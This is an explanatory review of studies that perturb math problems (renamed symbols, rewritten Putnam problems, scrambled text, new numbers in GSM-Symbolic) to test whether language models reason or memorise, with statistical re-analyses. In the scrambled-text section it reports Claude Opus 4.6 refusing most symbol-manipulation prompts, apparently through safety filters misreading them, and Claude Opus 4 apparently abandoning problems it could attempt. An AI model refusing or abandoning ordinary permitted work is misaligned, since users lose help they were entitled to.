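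The expressions that ASyMOB inserts change both how a problem looks and how much work it takes. In *Beyond Accuracy: Diagnosing Algebraic Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) try to vary only the amount of work. Their program generates the expressions and increases one source of difficulty at a time, such as the depth of nested brackets or the number of steps that depend on each other. SymPy checks every problem before a model sees it. In one series, models add up products of single digits, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5. All seven models tested solved every problem with up to 12 products, and the accuracy of all seven collapsed between 20 and 30 products, although the largest model had about thirty times as many weights as the smallest.

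The paper attributes this to a hard limit in the architecture of language models. The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because the seven models tested (GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku among them) are older ones that don't reason at length before answering. Success also depends heavily on the method a model uses. In another series, which asked models to add the same number up to 300 times, Claude 3.5 Haiku was always right because it multiplied instead, while Llama 3 8B failed from 25 repetitions on. The grading also accepts any answer within 0.5% of the right one, so a model can pass a multiplication of two 15-digit numbers with a good estimate.

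*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) also tests single steps, as Meadows and colleagues did. It generates linear equations with worked solutions and asks models for the first invalid step. Its definition of validity is more careful than agreement with an annotation. For example, squaring both sides of x = 2 gives x² = 4, which is also true for x = −2. The test accepts such a step only if the solution later checks every candidate against the original equation and discards the false ones, so a model can't judge the step by its form alone.

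*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) uses computer algebra to check a model's steps as it writes them. When a check fails, the program points out the mistake and the model continues from there. On ASyMOB, this raised the accuracy of three open models by 1.4 to 5.6 points and removed between 1.8% and 14.9% of their wrong answers. Most of the wrong answers remained, so either the checks missed the decisive mistakes or the models couldn't correct them.

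*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) perturbs the solution instead of the problem, by inserting incorrect steps while a model is solving an equation. It also measures whether a model recovers after writing a wrong intermediate equation itself. For example, a model solving 2x − 12 = 6 might add 12 to both sides but write 2x = 20 instead of 2x = 18. If it then divides by 2 and writes x = 10, it has applied the division rule correctly to its own wrong equation. If it writes x = 9, that solves the original equation but doesn't follow from the line above. A test that grades only the final answer would give full marks to the second solution and none to the first.

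## Do answers survive new symbols, names or wording?

A model that has learned a rule of algebra should apply it correctly whatever the letters are. In the derivations of Meadows and colleagues, switching to Greek letters made small fine-tuned models perform worse and made no difference to GPT-4, but those derivations were only a few lines long. Hao and colleagues made the same kind of change to the much harder Putnam competition problems mentioned earlier and tested 18 models on them.

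### New symbols in Putnam problems

The PutnamGAP dataset contains 1,051 problems from 1938 to 2024. Of these, 803 require a proof and 248 require a calculated answer. A language model grades each solution against a reference, and a proof fails if it skips a single logical step.

For every problem, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 proposes new names of four kinds, and a program then swaps them in. In the buoy problem mentioned earlier, for example, two of the symbols get these names:

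| Kind of name | Radius r becomes | Volume V becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful: describes the quantity | radius | volume |
| Unrelated: ordinary words | monument | calendar |
| Misleading: mathematical terms for something else | perimeterlength | surfacearea |
| Garbled: a random string | qzxwvtnp | mnbvcxza |

The program's check for names already in use doesn't catch symbols that are also English words. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers renamed the symbols in a model's own partial solution. Replacing the parameter a with "coefalpha" also replaced the article "a", so "a randomly chosen point" became "coefalpha randomly chosen point".

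Here are the original scores of some of the models, in percent, and the change in points after each kind of renaming. The last column is for problems that o3 rewrote more thoroughly.

| | Original | Helpful | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | −3.1 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | −1.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 | −4.8 | −14.6 |
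| o3 | 51.5 | +1.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −12.9 |
| o4-mini | 41.5 | +1.5 | −3.2 | −3.0 | −1.1 | −12.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | −3.5 | −4.3 | −4.8 | −5.1 | −12.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.9 | −1.5 | −3.7 | −2.9 | −2.3 | −10.1 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −3.4 |
| Average of all 18 | 28.3 | −0.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −10.0 |

The paper's summary reports that o3 lost 4.7 points under renaming, but that figure is for garbled names, the worst of the four kinds for o3. With helpful names, o3 gained 1.3 points, and across all four kinds it lost an average of 2.3 points.

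The choice of name clearly matters, not just its length, because helpful names are also much longer than a single letter but did almost no harm on average. Garbled names may cause trouble simply because they are easy to miscopy. When Hao and colleagues told o3 to change the garbled names back into clear symbols before solving, its score on 100 problems rose from 48% to 58%, though this could be chance (p = 0.08).

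The flip rate looks much worse than the score gap. With helpful names, the 18 models together failed 30.0% of the problems they had solved in the original form. Their average score hardly changed, so they must also have solved nearly as many problems that they had originally failed. With garbled names, the flip rate was 35.7%, only about 6 points higher. If helpful names do little harm, most of the flips in both cases probably come from the run-to-run variation that also affects unchanged problems. When four of the models retried renamed problems they had failed, with no help, they solved about a quarter of them.

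PutnamGAP accidentally includes some unchanged problems. In the buoy problem, the letters appear only in the official solution, so all four "renamed" questions are identical to the original. Problems like this make the average score gap smaller. If they made up a third of the dataset, an average loss of 3.2 points would mean a loss of 4.8 points on the problems that changed.

Renaming may also make a well-known problem harder to recognise. Putnam problems and their solutions are in print, and renaming doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that recognises a problem can still use what it has memorised. Renaming lowered the models' scores by an average of 2.7 points on the 518 problems already used in an earlier dataset, Putnam-AXIOM, and by 1.8 points on the other 533. Contamination would produce this pattern if the first group is more common in training data, but the two groups may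 also differ in difficulty or subject.

A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did no better. On a sample of 100 problems, it lost between 3.5 and 8.1 points under the first three kinds of renaming and 11.8 points with garbled names. Only the last loss is statistically significant (p = 0.02), and it would not remain significant after a correction for four tests.

### Problems rewritten around the same solution

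The rewritten problems on which o3 lost 12.9 points are the method-preserving alterations described earlier, so the loss does not measure the effect of a preserving change. To make each one, o3 splits the official solution into steps, labels each step with its method, puts in new values or objects, redoes the steps and writes a question to match.

One original problem asks for the length of the curve y² = x³ from the origin to the point where its tangent makes an angle of 45° with the x-axis. The rewrite asks for the length of y⁴ = 16x⁶ between the points where the tangent makes angles of 30° and 60°. o3 solved the original by integrating along the curve. For the rewrite, it found the two points correctly but then gave the straight-line distance between them. Since o3 had just solved a problem of the same kind, it seems to have failed to carry the method over.

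But many rewrites are also harder than their originals. Hao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another language model, compare the two problems in each pair without being told which was the original. It rated 537 pairs equally hard, 487 harder after rewriting and 27 easier. On the 537 equal pairs, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, against about 10 on the whole dataset. Accuracy on the other 514 pairs must then have fallen by about 16 or 17 points, which accounts for roughly four fifths of the total drop.

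The equal pairs started from a lower accuracy (21.5% compared with 28.3%), so they had less room to drop. But the relative drop was also smaller, at 16% compared with 35%. On the same 537 problems, the most harmful kind of renaming lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. So when the difficulty stayed about the same, rewriting lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points more than renaming did. A language model's judgement of difficulty is not very reliable evidence, but the drop was also smaller, at 5.6 points, in a second check that kept only the 333 pairs of similar length.

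Some rewrites are faulty as well. Hao and colleagues give four examples of o3's failures, and two of them don't work as intended. In the first, the original problem lets the solver choose between a question about determinants and one about a quadratic polynomial, and o3 solved the polynomial one. The rewrite asks only about determinants, so o3's failure there can't show that it failed to reuse a method it had used before.

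The second example starts from three series:

u = 1 + x³/3! + x⁶/6! + …
v = x + x⁴/4! + x⁷/7! + …
w = x²/2! + x⁵/5! + x⁸/8! + …

The original asks for a proof that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1 for every x, which is true. The rewrite, as the paper gives it, changes the first term of u from 1 to 2, leaves v and w unchanged, and asks for a proof that the same expression is always 8. The expression is 8 at x = 0 but about 8.008 at x = 1. Doubling all three series would have made the claim true. o3 could not have proved the false claim and should have pointed out the mistake, but it also made a real error in another part of the problem.

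Five copies of o3 had to approve each rewrite unanimously, twice in a row. Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed rewrite has less than one chance in ten billion of passing. Their calculation assumes that the five copies make independent mistakes, but copies of one model tend to make the same ones. It also needs the rate at which the judges accept bad rewrites, but the error rate it uses comes from an audit of 25 rejected rewrites, which can only find good ones that were wrongly rejected. A manual check of 10% of the accepted rewrites found no substantive errors, so faulty ones may be rare, but the printed example shows that they can't be ignored when interpreting individual failures.

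### Equivalent numbers that take more work

*GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) is a word-problem counterpart to ASyMOB's equivalence variants. It replaces numbers in GSM8K problems with equivalent but less obvious expressions. In an invented example, "Ana has 12 pencils" becomes "Ana has √144 pencils". Among the models tested, which had 7 to 72 billion weights, those specialised in mathematics kept most of their accuracy, while general-purpose models lost a significant part of theirs.

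The test that Negi and colleagues present as a way to distinguish reasoning from memorization changes more than a problem's appearance. The solver also has to know what a square root is, which most grade-school word problems don't require, and do an extra calculation for every replaced number. If a solver evaluates each expression correctly 97% of the time and a problem contains three of them, it will get all three right only about 91% of the time (0.97³). It would lose about 9% of its successes even if it handled the story perfectly and had memorized nothing.

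Researchers could separate the two effects by also giving the model the expressions alone. If it evaluates √144 correctly alone but fails in the pencil problem, it has trouble combining the two tasks. If it fails on √144 alone, the word problem adds no information. Replacing 12 with a sum such as 7 + 5 would be a milder change, since it adds a step but requires no new knowledge.

Models with about 7 billion weights performed similarly to the human participants on these modifications. People don't usually solve word problems by recalling GSM8K, so a loss of accuracy isn't strong evidence of memorization, at least for models of that size. Models with more than 70 billion weights were more accurate than the participants and lost less accuracy from the changes. The larger models may just be better at routine calculation, which the modifications also require, so this doesn't prove that they understand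 the mathematics better.

### Scrambled text

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, kept every number and every step of the mathematics and scrambled the text instead. They used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, and applied 13 transformations:

| Group | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| Substitutions (3) | "Not not" before numbers and adjectives; words replaced by opposites; terms wrapped in symbols, such as 7(p) for p |
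| Mixed problems (3) | A second problem alternates with the first, line by line, word by word or character by character |
| Reversals (3) | The order of the sentences, the words or the letters within each word is reversed |
| Layouts (4) | The text zigzags across several rows, runs around a rectangle, or winds through a grid horizontally or vertically |

A program can undo each transformation exactly, so no information is lost. The prompt explains each rule in plain English, except for the double negation, which needs no explanation. For the opposites and wrappers, the problem lists what each term now means. The list matters because 7(p) would normally mean 7 times p.

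GPT-5.4 lost 3% of accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%. Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%. All models did relatively well on the substitutions, the transformations most like renaming. The closed models in this test are the strongest in any study discussed here, but they date from the first months of 2026, so the results may not hold for models from later that year.

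A model's score can depend heavily on how the text is laid out. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text wound through the grid horizontally and 65% when it wound vertically. The problems were the same, so the mathematics can't account for the 34-point difference. Qwen3-30B scored 0% when two problems alternated character by character. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, pieces that often contain several letters. A vertical layout or a character-by-character mixture breaks up the usual tokens, so the model has to reassemble the words before it can start on the problem.

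Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest losses, 52%, mostly because it refused to answer and the benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer. It refused the vast majority of prompts that involved manipulating individual symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to get around its restrictions.

To get credit, a model has to accept the task, decode the text and then solve the problem. If a is the share of prompts it accepts, d the share of those it decodes correctly, and s the share of the decoded problems it solves, then

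score = a × d × s.

A model that solves 95% of the original problems will score about 43% on the scrambled versions if it accepts 45% of the prompts, decodes all of those correctly and still solves 95% of them. It appears to lose 52 points, although its mathematics is as good as before. A refusal reflects the model's rules for accepting requests, which may matter to a user, but it contains no mathematical step to assess. A model that decodes a 3 as an 8 and then reasons correctly has made a reading error, and its answer may even be right for the problem as decoded.

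The limit on output length also causes failures that aren't mathematical. Each answer could have up to 32,000 tokens, and the benchmark counts reaching the limit as a failure. Nemotron-7B averaged about 27,000 tokens per answer on the rectangle layout and got none right. Some of its attempts presumably hit the limit before they reached the mathematics.

The simplest remedy is to have the model write out the decoded problem before solving it, and to grade the decoding separately. Researchers could then compare accuracy on the correctly decoded problems with accuracy on the original versions of those problems. The two sets would need to match because short problems are probably easier to decode and may also be easier to solve.

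Golikov and colleagues instead gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on that problem than when they got it alone. The problems needed no decoding, so having a long text before a problem seems to hurt performance too. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the 47% or 53% came from decoding, because it replaced the scrambling with a different source of difficulty.

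On PutnamGAP, Claude Opus 4 failed some problems with misleading names that it had solved in their original form. Of these failed answers, 63% were very short or less than a quarter as long as its original answers, compared with 1% when the names were unrelated. Hao and colleagues think that the model abandoned the problems with short answers. If so, much of its 4.8-point loss with misleading names comes from not attempting the algebra rather than from getting it wrong.

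### New stories and rephrased questions

Rewording a problem in ordinary language is less disruptive, but it's harder to make sure the meaning stays the same. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) used two language models to write four new versions of each of 130 high-school competition problems. The numbers and answer were supposed to stay the same, but the names, story, wording and variable all changed together, so a drop in accuracy can't be traced to any one of these changes.

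Of the 34 models tested, 28 scored lower on the new versions. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, a difference of one problem in 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2 points. The largest loss was 11.5 points, for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

The paper's main example, however, changes the problem. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs as it would be if x of Nate's dogs went to Denali. This gives

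(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x),

so x = 5. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and the ratio is that of her first editions to his signed copies. If Bob gives Alice y signed copies, he has fewer signed copies, but she has no more first editions than before. Read literally, the equation becomes

(16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y),

and y = 8. A model that answers 8 has read the question correctly but gets no credit.

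This may have influenced the design of the whole dataset. In a pilot test with a single problem, apparently this one, Kirtane and colleagues compared four kinds of change. GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, solved the original in all five attempts, and always solved it with a new variable or with only the story changed to cataloguing books. They failed nearly every attempt at the two complete rewordings, in which the two people own different kinds of thing. The researchers then chose the last kind of change for the full dataset, partly because the strongest models did worst on it. They checked the generated versions by hand, so most may be sound, but a handful of mistakes like this could cause a loss of one or two points.

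Singh and colleagues tested the same models on ordinary paraphrases of GSM8K problems and on new stories that keep the problems' numbers and calculation. Two human reviewers checked every story. GPT-5 lost 0.1 points on the paraphrases and 2.6 on the new stories, while Llama 3.1 405B lost 1.1 and 6.8. All 14 models did significantly worse on the new stories than on the original problems.

The larger loss may partly reflect the filter described earlier, which removes many of the stories that three other models all solved. The size of the loss depends on how strict the filter is. For stories based on GSM8K problems that earlier researchers had altered in other ways, most models lost between 7% and 19% of their accuracy with a medium filter, and the average loss reached about 28% with the strictest one. Because the new stories keep the original answers, the test is better at finding models that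 a new story confuses than models that have memorized the answers.

*InvariantBench*, by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, presents each of 1,200 problems in four equivalent forms. The problems cover 16 tasks from three families of reasoning, so the averages don't measure mathematical reasoning alone. Strong models lost 1% to 5% of accuracy on the altered forms, and smaller ones lost more than 10 points. Most models were fully consistent on fewer than 5% of the problems, the best models on more than 48%, and people on more than 98%.

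Part of the gap in consistency between the models and people comes from errors that the models would also make on unaltered problems, which helps explain why consistency is so low when accuracy falls so little. If full consistency means getting all four forms right, a model with a rate below 5% fails at least one form of more than 95% of the problems, so its average accuracy over the four forms is at most 76%. The human result is still useful because it suggests that the four forms are equivalent to a careful reader.

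### Do stronger models lose less?

The studies above use different problems and different changes, so comparing strong models from one study with weak models from another would tell us little. Within *MathRobust-LV*, the two best models lost almost nothing, while many of the smallest lost between 2 and 12 points. Three weak models gained 2 or 3 points, but they solved only about a fifth to a third of the original problems. In the middle of the range, size did not reliably predict how much a model lost. Qwen3-32B, the best open model on the original problems, lost 4.4 points, while Qwen3-8B gained 1.8.

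On the Putnam problems, whether the stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, seems more fragile than GPT-4o depends on whether the drop is measured in points or relative to the original score. With garbled names, Gemini lost 5.4 points and GPT-4o lost 1.8. But GPT-4o solved only 6.5% of the original problems, so its relative drop was about 28%, compared with 7% for Gemini.

*FormInv* (2026) compares nine models on paraphrased theorems and finds that the more accurate ones are also much more consistent, with a correlation of −0.97 between accuracy and the paper's measure of inconsistency. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that is nearly always right makes too few errors to be very inconsistent. When the paraphrase reversed the order of a comparison, Claude Sonnet failed in 16.7% of cases and GPT-4o in none. When it changed the connecting words, every model failed in 22.2% of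 cases.

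## Do models stay correct when the numbers change?

Changing the numbers in a problem is a stricter test of memorization than changing the names, because a remembered answer no longer helps. Researchers usually change the numbers with templates, so that a program can compute the right answer to each version.

### One template

One template, based on a GSM8K problem, is about a woman who gets out building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the number of toys to a stated total. The task is to find how many balls were in the tube.

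| Placeholder | Range in the template | Original problem | A generated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks, x | 5 to 100 | 31 | 71 |
| Stuffed animals, y | 5 to 100 | 8 | 47 |
| Stacking rings, z | 5 to 100 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 100 to 500 | 62 | 238 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 85 to 200 | 14 | 90 |

The program draws values from the ranges and keeps only arithmetically consistent combinations. It then computes the answer as total − (x + y + z), here 238 − 148 = 90. The woman's name is also a placeholder.

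Many templates also need a divisibility condition. In another template, a quarter of the people at a conference leave after an hour. With 29 engineers and 15 artists, 11 of the 44 people leave, but with 30 engineers the number leaving would be 11.25. The program may therefore use only totals that are multiples of four.

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024), by Srivastava and colleagues, is an early project of this kind. They rewrote part of the MATH benchmark as programs that generate new versions of its problems, and planned to release a new set every quarter so that models would always be tested on versions they had not seen. They call the difference between a model's score on the static problems and its score on the new versions the "reasoning gap", and describe building a model with no gap as an open goal.

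### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test with new numbers is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K test problems, including the one about the toys, into templates and generated 50 variants of each. This gave them 50 sets of 100 problems, each with one variant of every template. They tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights and four models from OpenAI. Each prompt contained eight solved examples with their steps written out. The open models ran at temperature zero.

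The last column of the table is a calculation from the average scores, explained below. The other columns are from the paper.

| | Score on the 100 originals | Average over the 50 sets | Standard deviation between sets | Standard deviation expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92 | 88.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
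| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80 | 74.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The researchers report that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the originals than they did on average across the sets of variants. (Their results table shows 22, but that includes GPT-4o, whose two scores differed by 0.1 points.) Each model's score also varied from set to set. Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart.

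Mirzadeh and colleagues then changed the names and the numbers separately. When only the names changed, the average score stayed close to the original and scores varied less between sets. When only the numbers changed, the average fell further, and it was usually lowest when both changed. Memorization and harder arithmetic explain this pattern equally well. A model that has memorized the original answer can still use it when the names change but not when the numbers do. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which new names can't.

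GSM-Symbolic also tests longer problems. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a discount on large bills. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one added clause and 44.8% with two, while o1-preview stayed between 92% and 96% at all three levels.

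These results and a further test with irrelevant statements led Mirzadeh and colleagues to hypothesize that language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate the reasoning steps in their training data. They also suggest contamination as one explanation for the higher scores on the original questions.

### How much variation should chance produce?

In 2025, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov re-analysed these results for ICLR Blogposts and disputed most of that interpretation. They started with the differences between sets, which the original paper treats as surprising. Suppose a model gets each problem right with probability p. Its number of right answers in a set of 100 then follows a *binomial distribution*, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin, with standard deviation

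√(100 × p × (1 − p)).

For Phi-3.5-mini, p is 0.821 and the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points, slightly more than the observed 3.4. The observed standard deviation is below the binomial one for all 25 models. The 12- and 15-point ranges are also unsurprising, since the best and worst of 50 random draws are normally about 4.5 standard deviations apart.

The sets vary less than the formula predicts probably because some templates are harder than others. If a model solves variants of template t with probability pₜ, and p is the average of these probabilities, the variance of its score on a set is

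Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ) = 100 × p(1 − p) − Σ (pₜ − p)².

When the templates differ more in difficulty, the last term is larger and scores vary less between sets. A model that solved every variant of some templates and no variants of the others would get the same score on every set.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone who has understood a grade-school problem should solve it whatever the names are, so a coin toss is the wrong comparison. The two sides are answering different questions. The binomial formula shows that the variation is no larger than the models' error rates imply. The variation still shows that the models solve some variants of a template and fail others, which an ideal reasoner would not do. But it doesn't show whether they fail because of a slip in addition, a misread sentence or a copied pattern.

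The growing variation on longer problems has a similar explanation. Binomial variance is largest when accuracy is 50%, so any fall in accuracy from 90% towards 50% increases it.

### Is the drop itself more than chance?

The 100 originals are only one set, so a model's score on them also depends partly on luck. Phi-3.5-mini's score on the originals was 5.9 points above its average on the variants, or about 1.7 standard deviations. The significance test in the original paper doesn't account for luck in the score on the originals, because it treats that score as exact.

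Ivanova and colleagues instead used Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both scores. Three models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Because they had only total scores, Ivanova and colleagues could not run a paired test and may have missed some real drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions.

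Two of the four significant results also rest on doubtful figures. Gemma-7b appears to lose 24.4 points on the variants and Llama3-8b to gain 13.6. However, the published table gives each model the same average and standard deviation on the variants as its instruction-tuned version (one trained further to follow requests), although the two versions' scores on the originals differ by 17 points for Gemma-7b and 13 for Llama3-8b. The same duplication occurs in three other pairs of models, so the table probably lists one version's results twice. When Długosz and colleagues ran the models again, the two versions got different scores in all five pairs. Gemma-7b lost only 0.3 points, and Llama3-8b lost 7.6.

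Taken together, the models' results give some evidence of a drop. The ICLR re-analysis compared seven models, one from each family or product line, and found a drop with p = 0.047 for the largest versions and 0.078 for the smallest. But all seven answered the same 100 originals. If these happened to be a little easier than the variants, every model would do worse on the variants, whether or not it had memorized anything.

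### Larger numbers

The originals were probably easier. In the toy template, the original total of 62 and answer of 14 both lie outside the published ranges, so the template cannot generate the original problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they checked that the original values satisfy all the conditions of a template, but this check apparently didn't cover the ranges.

To estimate the effect, Ivanova and colleagues gave two models simple additions such as 147 + 562. According to the curve they fitted to Phi-3.5-mini's answers, it adds two one-digit numbers correctly about 97% of the time, two two-digit numbers 95% and two three-digit numbers 92%. The toy problem needs three sums, and any slip makes the final answer wrong. They estimated how often each model would get all three right with the published ranges, and with smaller ranges that include the original values:

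| | Published ranges | Smaller ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 98.2% | 99.0% |

For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated difference of 4.5 points is close to its actual drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. (Its average score on the variants is also 82.1%, but this is a coincidence.) A model that planned every solution perfectly could therefore still lose several points. However, this estimate covers only one of the 100 templates and treats the problem's subtraction as another addition. For Llama3-8b-instruct, larger numbers would make almost no difference.

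Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this problem. They chose ranges close to the original values, but had to widen them somewhat to get enough variants. They also extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and checked whether the two sides of each were equal. They were equal in 98.9% of the equations on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic, and Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that arithmetic is unlikely to explain the large drops on their longest problems.

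But small differences add up over several steps. If a solution has four equations, 98.9% accuracy on each gives 95.7% for the whole solution, and 98.3% gives 93.4%. That would account for about 2 of the 7.9 points that Gemma2-9b-it lost, so arithmetic seems to explain part of this model's drop but not most of it.

### Running twenty of the models again

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the 21 open models themselves, so they had a result for every problem, which the ICLR re-analysis lacked. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average loss was 5.3 points, so the drop does reappear. However, only one of the 8 significant results mentioned earlier, Phi-2's, remains significant after correcting for testing 20 models.

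The other models may also have dropped, because with only 100 originals, a true loss of 5 points is hard to distinguish from luck. The results support a modest average drop in this group of models much better than a claim about any one model.

The researchers also compared the whole numbers in the two sets of problems. The variants contain larger ones. At the size where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below it is 12 points lower in the variants. To see whether this matters, they gave every problem a *digit load*,

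γ = Σ log₁₀(n),

where the sum covers all the whole numbers written as digits in the text. Making any number ten times larger adds 1 to γ. The original toy problem has a digit load of about 5.1, and the version with 238 toys has about 7.4.

Their first regression is the mixed-effects equation given earlier. The second adds the digit load:

log(q/(1 − q)) = α + βV + δ(γ − γ̄) + uₜ.

As before, q is the probability of a right answer and β is the effect of being a variant. The new coefficient δ is the effect of one extra unit of digit load, and γ̄ is the average load. If the variants are harder only because of their larger numbers, β should be close to zero in the second regression.

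Here are the eight models with a significant drop. An *odds ratio* of 0.5 means the odds of a right answer are half as high for a variant as for its original.

| | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio, first regression | Odds ratio, with digit load | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
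| Gemma-2b | 19 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |

Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers account for the significance in half of these cases. The odds ratios support this more for some models than for others. For Phi-3.5-mini, the digit load explains about half of the effect (measured in log odds), which fits the estimate from the toy template. For Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it, the odds ratio barely changes, but their drops were only just significant, so a small change was enough to make them non-significant.

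The digit load is also a rough measure. It leaves out fractions, decimals, and the operations applied to the numbers. It gives 40 × 25 and 47 × 23 almost the same value, although the second is harder to calculate. Some of the remaining effect could therefore come from arithmetic.

### Arithmetic slips or learned patterns?

Another way to separate the causes is to change how the model has to answer. Długosz and colleagues ran the eight models again with four new prompts, which used the same eight example problems with their solutions written differently. A reworded prompt drops "Let's think step by step" and describes the steps differently. A structured prompt also lists the known quantities and the goal before the solution. With the two code prompts, one of them structured in the same way, the model writes a short Python program and the computer does the arithmetic.

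The reasoning behind the test is as follows. If the drop disappears only when the computer does the sums, the model was probably making arithmetic slips. If it disappears as soon as the wording of the examples changes, the model may have been following a familiar pattern of solution that works best on the original problems. These are the changes in score, in points, from the originals to the variants:

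| | Original prompt | Reworded | Structured | Code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −4.4 | −2.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | −8.5 | −0.3 | −5.8 | +2.4 | −2.9 |
| Gemma-2b | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-7b-it | −8.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Gemma-2-9b | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
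| Mathstral-7B | −6.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |

Phi-2 is the clearest case. Its drop stays significant with both natural-language prompts but disappears with code, as does the effect of large numbers. Its score on the variants rises from 39.7% to 66.6% when it only has to write the program, so it could evidently plan many solutions that it could not calculate. With the original prompt it also left many answers blank, which may account for part of the 20 points.

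For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the drop is significant only with the original prompt, and the digit load doesn't explain it. Długosz and colleagues conclude by elimination that these two models replicate patterns from their training data, but say they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to the prompt's format. Neither drop is significant after correction for testing 20 models.

Their explanations for two other models are weaker. They suggest that Gemma-2b has trouble tracking which number belongs to which object, because its drop disappears when the prompt makes it list the quantities first. But that prompt also lowered its score on the originals, from 21% with the reworded prompt to 12%, which closed most of the gap. Llama-3-8B's score on the originals fell from 55% to 21% and 16% with the two natural-language prompts. This was largely because it gave many empty answers, so the gap with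 those prompts is weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

The researchers tried the new prompts only on the eight models with a significant drop. Some of these models probably had unusually lucky scores on the originals, so their gaps would tend to shrink in any new run, whatever the prompt. Running the original prompt again with slightly different examples would show how much of the change is due to this selection.

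Some wrong answers combine an arithmetic slip with a mistake in the method. On the version of the toy problem with 238 toys, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and answered that the problem must contain an error. Because it subtracted in the wrong order, its answer would have been wrong even with the correct sum.

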